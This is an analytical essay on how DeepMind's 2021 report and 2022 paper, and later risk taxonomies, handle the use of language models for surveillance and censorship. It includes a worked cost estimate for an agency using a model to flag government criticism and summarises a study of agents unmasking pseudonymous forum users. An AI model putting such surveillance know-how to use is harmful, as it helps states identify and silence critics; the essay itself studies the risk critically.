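# Surveillance and censorship in DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks

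## What the 2021 report and the 2022 paper say

Laura Weidinger and 22 co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published the report *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in December 2021. It lists 21 ways text-generating AI systems might hurt people. One entry, "Illegitimate surveillance and censorship", covers using such systems to read other people's writing in bulk and pick out, for example, criticism of a government. In June 2022 the same team published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato et al., 2022), at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper kept the entry but cut it to three sentences.

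The team worked on the analysis from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, soon after OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model that could perform new tasks after seeing only a few examples. On 8 December 2021, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced the report together with two technical papers. One described Gopher, DeepMind's own large language model, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other described RETRO, a design that looks up passages in a huge text collection as it writes.

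Only the 2022 paper describes how the team identified the risks. DeepMind researchers held "horizon-scanning" workshops and discussions to collect problems that had already turned up in work with language models and to think of ones that had not. They then reviewed the literature to fill gaps, reading philosophy, political science, gender studies and technical safety research as well as policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. They did not use case studies or interviews, but suggest both for future research. Their absence hardly matters for most of the catalogue, but it matters more for censorship, because the people who know how a censor's office spends its money are mostly not AI researchers and mostly do not publish.

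The 2021 report lists 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, meaning harm from true but private or sensitive information; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from how people interact with chatbots; and a last group for automation, unequal access and the environment. The 2022 paper also gives the total as 21 but has only 20 headings, because it merges some entries on private information and misinformation and splits one on chatbots. Both list surveillance under malicious uses.

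### Language models as readers

A language model assigns a probability to a sequence of words or smaller pieces of text. The authors give the standard formula in both texts:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of the next piece given all the pieces before it. Training adjusts the parameters over many rounds so that the model gives high probability to its training text. To generate text, a program draws the next piece from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

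A classifier is a program that assigns texts to categories, for example "criticises the government" or "does not". Spam filters are a familiar example. Developers usually built classifiers by labelling many examples by hand and training a program for that single task. A user can instead give a large language model an instruction, a few labelled texts and a new unlabelled one, and the model predicts the missing label as the next word. Researchers call this few-shot classification.

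Surveillance is an odd fit in the 2021 report's chapter on malicious uses. Both texts state that they focus on models built to generate language, and the chapter opens with the automated generation of "targeted text or code". The texts define malicious uses by intent, as harms that arise because a person deliberately uses the model to cause them. The chapter's other three entries are disinformation, fraud and manipulation, and code for cyberattacks or weapons. In each, the model writes something, such as a fake news story, a scam email or a piece of malware. Someone who wants to monitor a population needs the model to read, and the output can be as short as yes or no.

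### "Anticipated" and "observed"

The 2021 report labels each entry as either an "observed risk" or an "anticipated risk". An observed risk is a well-documented problem that needs a mitigation strategy. For an anticipated risk, further analysis must "establish the likelihood and circumstances" in which it is a serious concern. Eleven entries are observed risks and ten are anticipated risks, including all four malicious uses.

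In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues defined observed risks as those that "have already been evidenced" in language models, and anticipated risks as those that have not but are "sufficiently likely to merit attention". This is a stronger claim than the 2021 report's, which left the likelihood of anticipated risks open. Weidinger and colleagues also expected more anticipated risks to become observed over time.

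Disinformation was the one malicious use that moved from anticipated in the 2021 report to observed in the 2022 paper. Surveillance, fraud and malicious code stayed anticipated, and unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated. The evidence cited for disinformation includes research in which human raters could not tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by people, and a college student's demonstration that GPT-3 could write a convincing fake blog post. The 2021 report had already cited both while classing the risk as anticipated. Both show what a model can do when a researcher or a prankster uses it, but neither is a case of a propagandist using one.

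So a risk could count as "observed" without a real campaign by a bad actor. By that standard, a published demonstration that a language model can reliably identify political dissent might have been enough to move surveillance to "observed" too. The 2021 entry on surveillance cites strong results on classifying text in general but none on classifying dissent, which would be one reason to leave its label unchanged. But neither the report nor the paper gives a test for when a label should change, so this is a guess.

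Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, described how Google DeepMind tried to check such forecasts against what actually happened. They called the monitoring of real-world incidents a "critical complement" to foresight. Monitoring works reasonably well for a biased chatbot, since users notice the bias and complain. But a security agency that sorts its citizens' messages has good reason to keep this secret, and the people whose messages it sorts may never find out. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence that surveillance isn't happening than it would be for most other harms in the taxonomy.

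### The 2021 entry

The entry, section 2.4.5 of the report, opens with an invented exchange in a box. A user asks a model to look through some text written by people and flag anything that criticises the government. The report doesn't identify the user or the government, and it gives no reply from the model, only a note that it complies. The reply could be accurate and the harm would come from what the user does with it, whereas in many of the report's other boxes the harm is visible in the reply itself, as when the model gets the traffic rules of India and Britain wrong. Straight after the box, the report labels the risk as anticipated.

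The "Problem" text first discusses surveillance in general. Collecting large amounts of information about people has raised worries about censorship and damage to public discourse. Sifting it once took "millions of human analysts", but AI increasingly does the work. The text then discusses language models, which let a user build a classifier from a few samples that identifies a specific type of text with high accuracy. Such a classifier might find political dissent at scale, which might make it cheaper to identify dissenters and censor selectively.

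They add two indirect effects. The first is the chilling effect, in which people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. This widens the harm considerably, since it reaches people whose writing no classifier ever flags. It can happen even if the classifier works badly, as long as people believe somebody is running one. The second is that censorship of web text, such as online encyclopedias, can degrade a language model that later trains on it. This is a real concern but a strange one to find here, because the language model is harmed and nobody is misusing it.

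The entry has no example of surveillance under its "Examples" heading. The authors point to models' scores on a language-understanding benchmark and to the detection of hate speech on social networks, and infer that malicious actors "may develop or misuse such classifiers". The word "may" occurs five times in the short entry, including in every sentence about deliberate misuse of a language model. An appendix matches each risk with supporting references. The only one for surveillance is a report on social media surveillance that the democracy watchdog Freedom House published in 2019, the year before GPT-3 was released.

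The entries for the other three malicious uses each include a passage of "additional considerations" on complications such as how hard it is to tell a scammer's request from a novelist's. The surveillance entry lacks this passage, which would have been the natural place to discuss how often this kind of classifier makes mistakes, or what separates legitimate from illegitimate surveillance.

### The 2022 entry

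The 2022 version has three sentences. One is about how mass surveillance has moved from human analysts to machine learning tools, one is about the concerns this raises, and one, which begins with "Conceivably", is about language models.

| Point | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented exchange with a compliant model | Yes | No |
| Surveillance once took millions of analysts | Yes | Yes |
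| General concerns about mass surveillance | Censorship, public discourse | Privacy rights, democratic values |
| Classifiers built from a few samples | Yes | No |
| Political dissent as the target | Yes | No |
| Lower cost and greater efficacy of surveillance | Yes | Yes |
| Chilling effects | Yes | No |
| Effect of censored text on later models | Yes | No |
| Benchmark and hate-speech examples | Yes | No |

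The 2022 paper says that language models might make mass surveillance cheaper and more effective, but it doesn't explain how, and the entry no longer mentions dissidents or people who fall silent. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to go back to the 2021 report, which at least gives a chain of steps to check.

The 2022 paper does not explain these cuts. It says that it treats anticipated risks "at a coarser level of detail" than observed ones, and it applies this rule well beyond surveillance, cutting the entry on malicious code to two sentences. The rule explains why the surveillance entry is shorter, but not the choice of what to drop. The paper's scope does not explain that choice either. It excludes risks that arise in training, which might seem to rule out the point about censored text, but the 2021 report included that point even though it also concentrated on models in operation.

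The summary tables changed in the opposite direction. The 2021 table's list of harms from malicious use covered public discourse, fraud, disinformation and malicious code, but not surveillance, although the title of the surveillance entry appeared just below. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues added "Augment illegitimate mass surveillance" to the list. But the evidence column cites only work on disinformation for the whole area of malicious use. Someone who reads only the table could easily assume that the surveillance harm had been documented.

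### The border with information hazards

The 2021 report also discusses surveillance outside its own entry, most importantly under information hazards. It warns that a language model may correctly infer a person's religion, sexual orientation or political views from what that person writes, and that this could hurt people if "governmental surveillance agencies or employers" relied on these inferences. The 2022 paper drops the reference to agencies but adds a warning that such inferences could be used to create detailed profiles of individuals without their knowledge or consent.

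The taxonomy's categories of information hazards and malicious surveillance can overlap because it defines the first by what the model outputs and the second by what the user intends. An information hazard arises when a model reveals or infers something true and private, which can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Surveillance as a malicious use begins with a person who sets out to monitor others. The 2021 report illustrates the inference of private facts, which it lists under information hazards, with an example that fits both categories. A hypothetical user asks about a politician's personal life, and the report notes in brackets that this user intends to bribe, blackmail, stalk or harass.

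In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with web access could identify pseudonymous writers. They removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then asked an agent to identify each user. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers caution that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages are making little effort to stay anonymous.

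This is an information hazard because of what it outputs, and it is also surveillance when someone uses it to find critics. Lermen and colleagues give the same reason for the change as the surveillance entry does, which is that the work takes less effort. A skilled investigator could have spotted the same clues, but only by spending hours on each person.

The study also shows a gap in the 2021 report, which moves from classifiers that identify dissent to the lower cost of "identifying dissenters" as if these were one task. A classifier finds the critical post, but if the writer used a pseudonym, someone still has to identify them. That step belongs to the part of the taxonomy about inferring private facts.

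## The argument that language models make surveillance cheaper

The 2021 entry's argument about cost has four steps, each with its own evidence: the text already exists in bulk, people used to sift it, a few examples can now turn a language model into a classifier that does the sifting, and cheaper sifting leads to more surveillance and more silence.

Few people would dispute that there is text to monitor. Weidinger and colleagues cite three works on why collecting it is worrying: a report on corporate tracking from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; an article by Stahl on mass surveillance and the public sphere; and an essay on privacy by Véliz. All three came out before GPT-3, so the argument about language models in particular rests on the other sources.

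### What the two million analysts did

The entry cites an October 2013 CNN story by Hunt and Xu for the "millions of human analysts". Reason's *China Reportedly Employs Around 2 Million People To Police the Internet* (2013) reprints the story's opening, which attributes the figure of two million to Chinese state media. The figure comes from a newspaper, the Beijing News, and other outlets relayed more of its report. According to the BBC's *China employs two million microblog monitors state media say*, the analysts gathered opinions from microblogs and wrote reports for decision-makers, and did not have to delete anything. One of them, Tang Xiaotao, typed clients' keywords into an application, collected negative opinions about the clients and sent them a report. Boehler adds in the South China Morning Post that most of the analysts were government employees, and that the analysts looked for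 accusations of corruption and poor governance and briefed local leaders every day.

So in 2013 software was already doing the first sift. The workforce was also larger than reading alone would seem to require. Sina Weibo, the largest Chinese microblog, carried about 100 million posts a day. At ten seconds a post and eight hours a day, roughly 35,000 people could have read them all. The analysts also watched other sites, and many offices probably read the same posts, but two million analysts is still nearly 60 times as many. They probably spent most of their time on something other than reading raw text, so the figure is a poor guide to what automated reading would save. However, language models can also summarise opinion and draft reports for officials. The entry's argument covers only classification, and would have been stronger if it had covered the analysts' whole job.

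The entry cites two sources for the claim that AI increasingly does this work: Andersen's 2020 article in The Atlantic, "The Panopticon Is Already Here", and a Freedom House report, *Social Media Surveillance* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2019). *Social Media Surveillance* found advanced monitoring programmes in at least 40 of the 65 countries it covered. It also gives prices. The Chinese firm Semptian charged $1.5 million to $2.5 million to monitor the online activities of five million people, or 30 to 50 cents per person. Kazakhstan reportedly paid $4.3 million for a tool that used deep learning to "detect materials that discredit the state". This task is very close to the request in the entry's invented exchange, and press reports of the purchase date from 2018. By the time GPT-3 was released, an agency's alternative to a language model was often other software.

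### A few examples, or high accuracy

The entry's claim about "only a few training samples" is based on *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They put 32 solved examples of each task into the model's input and did not adjust its parameters.

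| System | Labelled examples | SuperGLUE score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 32 per task | 71.8 |
| BERT-Large, an older and smaller model | 125,000 in total | 69.0 |
| Best system at the time | Full training, not few-shot | 89.0 |
| Human baseline | | 89.8 |

GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large, which is impressive. It was also 18 points below people.

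The entry says elsewhere that language models perform "on par or higher than human baselines" on SuperGLUE, and cites three other papers for this. Those scores came from models that developers had trained on the benchmark's own labelled data, in one case with machine-written examples added. None of the cited systems achieved better-than-human accuracy from only a handful of examples, though a reader could easily think that one did.

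GPT-3's scores on individual tasks also varied widely around its average. It scored 92% at choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but 49.4%, no better than guessing, at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, for example to decide whether one paraphrases the other. None of the eight tasks involves spotting political dissent.

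If a person can label a text in ten seconds and earns $5 an hour, labelling 125,000 texts takes about 350 hours and costs about $1,700, so few-shot classification would save a security ministry little money. The saving in time and expertise seems more important to me. A local police office with no machine learning staff could set up a classifier in an afternoon and change it the next day when a new scandal breaks.

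The model doesn't have to be very large. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) reported results similar to GPT-3's from far smaller models, using 32 labelled examples per task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. Small models cost less to run, and a surveillance agency has plenty of unlabelled posts.

### What "95% of hate speech" measures

To show that classifiers work outside the laboratory, Weidinger and colleagues write that language models "proactively detect up to 95% of hate speech removed from social networks". Their source, Facebook's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020), gives the figure as 94.7%. KVIA's *Facebook says it's getting better at using AI* puts the total removed in the third quarter of 2020 at 22.1 million pieces of content. Schroepfer's *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that the company's figure rose to 97%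 in the last quarter of 2020.

It is easy to misread this number. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, defines it as the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before a user reported it. Two other measures matter more for surveillance:

- Recall is the share of the texts sought that a classifier finds.
- Precision is the share of the texts it flags that really are of the kind sought.

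On a network with 1,000 hateful posts, software might find 95 and users might report five more. If the company removes all 100, its proactive rate is 95%, but the software's recall is 9.5%, because 900 posts are still up. The proactive rate doesn't measure precision either, since it doesn't count the harmless posts that the software flagged. Rosen, a Facebook executive, acknowledged to AdExchanger that the real question was what the company had missed.

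Facebook's system is also an odd example of cheap classification from a few samples. Its engineers trained it continuously on data from the live platform, and some of its components processed images as well as text. They developed a more efficient design because the largest language models of the time were too slow to screen posts at that scale. Kantor mentions billions of dollars of investment and more than 35,000 people working on safety and security. Facebook's experience is decent evidence that automated reading works at enormous scale, but it is no evidence that the method is cheap.

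### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants to find criticism of the government among 10 million posts a day, and 1 post in 1,000 contains it. Hate speech was about as rare on Facebook, where Kantor put it at 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. Suppose also that a language model finds 90% of the posts that criticize the government and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

- Critical posts: 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000
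- Correct flags: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- False flags: 9,990,000 × 0.02 = 199,800
- Precision: 9,000 ÷ 208,800 ≈ 4.3%

More than 95% of the flags are wrong, although the model classifies about 98% of posts correctly. This happens whenever the targeted content is rare, because even a small error rate on a huge number of harmless posts produces far more false flags than correct ones. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,100 harmless posts.

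The cost depends on some further assumptions, all of them mine:

- A person reads a post in ten seconds, works eight hours a day for $5 an hour and makes no mistakes.
- The model processes 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per post, mostly instructions and examples that the agency has to resend each time, at $1 per million tokens.
- An older classifier gets 80% of posts right, whether critical or not, and costs nothing to run. This is the top of the 70 to 80% range that Shahbaz and Funk give for the accuracy of language-processing tools.
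- People check every flag.

| Method | Posts people read | Critical posts found | Precision of flags | Readers needed | Cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | n/a | 3,472 | $138,900 |
| Older classifier, then people | 2,006,000 | 8,000 | 0.4% | 697 | $27,900 |
| Language model, then people | 208,800 | 9,000 | 4.3% | 73 | $7,900 |

The claim that language models cut costs holds here, even with very low precision. But the older classifier already saves about $111,000 a day, and the language model saves only about $20,000 more. At prices above roughly $5 per million tokens, the language model would cost more than the older classifier and its 697 readers.

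An agency could also have the model check the flagged posts again for about $100. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, 8,100 correct flags and about 4,000 false ones would remain, for a precision of 67%. Four or five people could read those posts. In practice, precision would be lower because a model that misclassifies a post once will often do so again.

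The next expense is identifying who wrote the posts. The agents that Lermen and colleagues tested on pseudonymous profiles cost $1 to $4 per attempt. Trying this on all 208,800 flags would cost at least $209,000 a day, more than paying people to read everything. Even if human checkers first narrowed the flags down to the 9,000 real finds, each by a different author, identification would cost $9,000 to $36,000, which is still more than the reading. So once reading is cheap, identification becomes the larger cost for an agency that has only the text to work from. Many agencies have other information. Shahbaz and Funk describe how Chinese regulations give the state access to users' content and metadata, which makes it easy to find out who wrote what.

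### What happens to people who are flagged by mistake

Whether 199,800 false flags a day are a problem for the agency depends on what it does with flagged posts. If people check each one, the agency pays a modest amount in wages to review the false flags. If software deletes whatever the model flags, about 22 harmless posts disappear for each critical one. Users and advertisers would complain if a commercial platform did this, but a government that doesn't answer to the public might consider losing 2% of harmless posts acceptable.

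False flags are a bigger problem for watch lists, because they add up across a person's posts. Someone who writes 100 harmless posts has an 87% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A list of everyone ever flagged would soon include most active users and be useless, so a sensible agency would count each person's flags instead. The harmless poster would average two, while someone with ten critical posts among a hundred would average about eleven. Precision for single posts therefore understates how well an agency could pick out persistent critics. The agency could still pick out the wrong people, though. Shahbaz and Funk warn that false positives can put innocent people on government watch lists "often without their knowledge", with little chance of correcting the mistake.

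The entry cites a 2015 study by Kwon and co-authors for the chilling effect. Shahbaz and Funk call the effect well documented and say that activists and journalists become more inclined to censor themselves. Neither they nor Weidinger and colleagues estimate how large it is. False flags might well make it stronger. If people knew exactly which statements got them into trouble, they could avoid those and speak freely otherwise, but an error-prone classifier would give them reason to avoid politics altogether. I think false flags increase the harm much more than they weaken the argument about cost.

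### Keyword filters and older tools

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that language models change much. Censors had keyword filters long before GPT-3, and these cost almost nothing to run. Tang's office had keyword software backed by thousands of servers in 2013, and agencies that wanted deep learning could buy it by 2018. Reading may never have been the main constraint, since someone still has to decide which critics matter, find them, and arrest or intimidate them. That work requires police officers and prison cells, which a language model doesn't supply.

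The usual reply is that language models can understand paraphrase and allusion. Suppose a bridge collapses and someone posts that the transport minister's genius is once again plain for all to see. The post contains no forbidden word. A keyword filter could block the minister's name, but it would also block posts by the minister's admirers. Older classifiers did better than keyword filters but still struggled. Facebook's engineers listed sarcasm and slang among the things that disguise hate speech, and Shahbaz and Funk single out slang and languages other than English as prone to misclassification. The people who write this way are often the careful ones a security agency most wants to find. In the worked example, their posts would probably be overrepresented among the 1,000 critical posts that the model misses.

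The entry's own evidence for this reply is weak, because Brown and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-3 handled paraphrase poorly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so I wouldn't rely on that result today. But SuperGLUE and Facebook's removals don't measure how well a model recognises veiled political criticism, and an agency would need to know that before trusting the 90% recall in my example.

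I think the sceptic is right about the entry's comparison with millions of analysts. Older software had already replaced much of the reading, and much of the analysts' work wasn't reading. But the reply doesn't refute the narrower claim that language models can make it cheap to find criticism that keywords miss, and that they make this available to agencies that could never have built their own classifier. That may be a modest improvement for a large state with a mature censorship system, but it could give a provincial police force a system it would otherwise not have.

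The bottleneck point also applies less to censorship than to arrests. Deleting a post or hiding it from other users doesn't require police officers, so cheaper detection leads almost directly to more censorship. Police time limits arrests, although Shahbaz and Funk expect blanket monitoring to "undoubtedly lead to more arrests", especially where protections for free expression are weak.

### Censored text and later models

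Separately from the argument about cost, the entry claims that censorship can affect the quality of later language models. It bases this claim on *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021). Yang and Roberts compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia whose staff review edits before publication. They studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They did not test language models, but thought the same differences would probably appear in them.

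Yang and Roberts first measured how close political words were to positive and negative ones. Compared with the Wikipedia embeddings, the Baidu embeddings had "democracy" and related words closer to words for chaos and decline, and words for the Communist Party and social control closer to words for stability and prosperity. The researchers then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same roughly 5,000 labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. They tested the programs on more than 12,000 headlines containing politically sensitive words.

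Overall accuracy hardly changed. The best type of program got 82.8% right with the Baidu embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. But the mistakes were different. Programs using the Baidu embeddings tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively, and headlines about figures the Party admires more positively. One labelled as negative a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, which human readers and the Wikipedia version labelled as positive. The study found no reliable difference for headlines about surveillance and social control.

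The censored source did no worse on accuracy, so "quality" in the entry must mean political slant. Yang and Roberts caution that they can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias.

They expected dissidents to have more negative associations in the Baidu embeddings, but most did not, probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Of 18 people the Party denounces, two thirds had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia, although it is a sixteenth the size of Baidu Baike. A model trained only on censored text might therefore be bad at recognising the people and events its operators most want to find. An agency that wanted a good detector of dissent would then have to train it on dissidents' writing.

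## How later risk taxonomies changed the category

The next general list of harms from DeepMind's researchers, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), no longer includes surveillance or censorship. It sorts 21 harms into six areas that closely follow the earlier ones. The harms listed under malicious use are influence operations, fraud, defamation and security threats.

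The paper doesn't explain this. The most likely reason is that a footnote defines generative systems as those that produce new output "rather than analysing existing data". Flagging critical posts is analysis, so it would fall outside the paper's scope. This explanation is an inference and doesn't fit perfectly, because the same footnote includes large language models among generative systems, and the table's entry on privacy includes correctly inferring personal information, which is also analysis.

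The table marks each example as real or hypothetical, and those for defamation and security threats are hypothetical, so a shortage of real cases can't explain the change. The paper also defines malicious use as AI making harmful activity cheaper or easier, which is almost the same as the 2021 entry's claim about surveillance.

The omission mattered in practice because the paper used the table to look for gaps in safety testing. Weidinger and colleagues collected the tests they knew of by 10 October 2023, coded each by the harm it covered, and reported where tests were scarce, so they could not identify a gap for a harm missing from the table. They also coded tests by the model's output and ignored its input. This suits surveillance badly, since a model may take in a million people's posts and produce a short list of names.

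The framework would have suited surveillance well. It examines what a system can do, then how people use it, then its effects on society. An evaluation of surveillance could measure how accurately a model finds dissent, whether officials check what it flags before they act, and whether people write less about politics afterwards.

Industry benchmarks have a related problem. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented a preliminary test from a consortium of companies and academics. It has 13 hazard categories and 43,090 test prompts, which cover seven of the categories. It tests only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and graders judge whether the reply is safe. But the reply may not show whether a request serves surveillance, since a political scientist and a secret police officer could both ask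 to have posts sorted by political view, and the correct reply would be the same.

### Merged with disinformation

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, combined 1,725 risks from 74 documents into one database. They started from the 2022 paper's categories because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive taxonomies they found, then revised the categories whenever risks from other documents didn't fit. The supplement shows what happened to surveillance:

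| Stage | Label |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 paper | "Illegitimate surveillance and censorship", separate from disinformation |
| After coding 100 risks | "Disinformation and manipulation at scale" |
| After coding 100 more | "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" |

Surveillance was dropped from the labels and later returned as the middle item of a broader one. Slattery and colleagues give no specific reason for either change, but in the second round they revised several labels to cover more than "generating textual content in response to prompts". Surveillance may have returned for that reason, since it only requires a model to read.

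A decent argument for the merger is that a government can use what it learns from surveillance to target propaganda at its citizens, and that censorship and propaganda both shape what people get to read. The repository makes this case in its description of the merged category, which warns that these capabilities could converge into large-scale control over what people see, hear and believe. If a government does all of these things, separate entries would list parts of a single policy as different risks.

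But the short definition ties the whole category to the aim of manipulating politics, opinion or behaviour. A security service that reads posts to decide whom to arrest may not care about changing anyone's opinion, so it fits the definition only if "behaviour" is read very broadly.

The merger may also make surveillance look more widely discussed than it is. At least one risk in the merged category appears in 51% of the documents, but these include the 2023 DeepMind paper, whose harm table lists influence operations but not surveillance, and the MLCommons benchmark, which the category's description cites for false information about elections. The description cites only four documents on surveillance and censorship: the 2021 report, the 2022 paper, DeepMind's 2024 report on advanced AI assistants, and a 2022 article on AI governance by Wirtz and co-authors. Other documents in the database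 may discuss surveillance without being cited there. But three of the four come largely from DeepMind, and the claim that machines now do the work more cheaply than human analysts rests on the 2022 paper alone, so the database repeats the claim without adding evidence for it.

### What 22.1% of experts were worried about

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 risks, including the merged category. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

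The experts also named the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and "disinformation & influence" with 22.1%. The last is a shorter label for the merged category. The experts saw the category's full name and description, so they knew it included surveillance, but someone who reads only the article's charts would not.

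The 22.1% doesn't show how many experts worry about surveillance, because anywhere from none to all of those who chose the category might have had surveillance in mind rather than fake news. The number could also be higher than 22.1%, since an expert worried about surveillance could have chosen loss of privacy or power centralization instead. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may hide important distinctions within a category, and explain that finer ones would have overburdened participants. This is reasonable for a survey that already covered 24 risks, two scenarios and 14 sectors of the economy, but a single follow-up question to those who chose the category would have separated the two worries.

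The answers about responsibility are also hard to apply to surveillance. For most risks, the experts gave high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that these actors are ultimately responsible for protecting the public. That makes sense for fraud or foreign propaganda, but when a government monitors its own critics, the experts' answer makes that government partly responsible for protecting them from its own surveillance.

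### Kept as a separate problem

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gave "Surveillance and Censorship" its own heading. The paper is a research agenda with 18 challenges and more than 200 questions, each meant to be roughly the size of a dissertation. It lists surveillance under the malicious use of "dual-use capabilities", next to manipulation, cybersecurity, warfare, and biological and chemical hazards. It covers privacy separately, in a chapter on whether users can trust these systems.

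A separate heading makes sense in a research agenda because the research is different. A tool that detects machine-written propaganda doesn't measure how well a model finds veiled criticism of a minister. "Dual-use" is also a better term than "generative" for a model's ability to read, since a newspaper can use that ability to sort letters from its readers and a censor can use it to sort the whole public's letters.

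Anwar and colleagues define alignment as a system trying to behave as some person intends, and for simplicity they assume that person is the developer. They point out that alignment can make a system more dangerous if the developer wants it to be dangerous. Surveillance is a clear case, since a model that a security ministry has trained to find dissidents is aligned in this sense if it finds them accurately.

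DeepMind covered surveillance again in its 2024 report on AI assistants, which Slattery and colleagues cite for the danger that states could use AI to make illegitimate domestic surveillance more effective. The 2023 omission therefore probably reflects that paper's purpose more than a change of mind.

### Misuse, privacy or power

Some of the disagreement is about what kind of harm surveillance is. The repository's authors also recorded how their source documents describe the cause of each risk, and the three places where surveillance might belong look very different:

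| Category in the repository | Caused by human decisions | Intentional | Unintentional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation, surveillance, and influence | 72% | 89% | None recorded |
| Compromise of privacy | 26% | 13% | 55% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 69% | 35% | 33% |

These figures measure how people write about the risks, not how often each harm occurs. They show that classifying surveillance under privacy groups it with risks that authors mostly describe as accidents caused by AI systems, such as a model leaking its training data. Slattery and colleagues warn that "privacy" can mean either keeping a model from leaking data or being free from government surveillance, which they call very different risks.

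Privacy is the right category for unmasking pseudonymous writers, which the agents tested by Lermen and colleagues did. It fits the 2021 entry's main example less well, because someone who criticises the government in public under her own name has no secret for a classifier to reveal. Censorship fits the category even less well, because a platform can delete a post without learning anything about its author.

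The case for placing surveillance under concentration of power rests on its long-term effects. In its longer description of that category, the repository warns that governments could use centralised AI for aggressive censorship and surveillance, that people might come to accept this as normal, and that a regime which had built AI into its social control could be extremely hard to dismantle. These points draw partly on an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. Surveillance can therefore matter even to people who never post about politics, because it may weaken the opposition they would need if they ever wanted a different government. But the category is too broad to be the only one that covers surveillance. The short description given to the survey's experts is mostly about unequal wealth and access and doesn't mention surveillance, and some surveillance, such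 as an employer reading staff's posts, has little to do with control of a country.

Misuse describes the cause of surveillance well, since somebody has to decide to monitor other people. It fits official monitoring less well, because malicious use requires an intent to cause harm, and an official who sorts citizens' messages may believe she is protecting public order.

A better solution is to record the cause and the harm separately. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) did this for 499 publicly reported incidents. It treated malicious use as one possible cause and coded up to two harms and two groups of victims for each incident. Under this scheme, a police force's list of dissidents could count as malicious use that damages both privacy and political freedom. The paper also found that most incidents harmed people who had never used the system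 at fault, as is normal in surveillance.

However, the databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires the event to be sudden. Li and colleagues warn that harms which build up over time are unlikely to appear. A monitoring programme that runs quietly for ten years could therefore have no entries, even though the taxonomy has a category for it.

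### What makes surveillance "illegitimate"

Neither the 2021 report nor the 2022 paper defines "illegitimate", so both leave open which surveillance belongs in the category. Slattery and colleagues replaced the word with "malicious" in their short definition, and Anwar and colleagues left it out of their heading. The word matters because the same kind of classifier that finds hate speech for Facebook could also find the opposition for a censor.

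The simplest test of whether surveillance is legitimate is whether domestic law permits it. This test is easy to apply, and it would rule out a policeman looking up his former wife without authorisation. But a government could make any surveillance legitimate by legalising it. If a country made it a crime to insult the president and hired analysts to find the insults, their work would pass the test. The category would then exclude much of the concern in the 2021 entry.

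Human rights law sets a standard outside the state. The main UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects both privacy and free expression. Courts and UN bodies usually judge a restriction in three steps:

- Legality: a clear and public law must allow it.
- Necessity: it must serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety, that milder measures would not achieve.
- Proportionality: the damage to people's rights must not be excessive compared with the benefit.

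In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that public information can fall under the right to private life once the authorities systematically collect and store it, so the right may also cover public posts.

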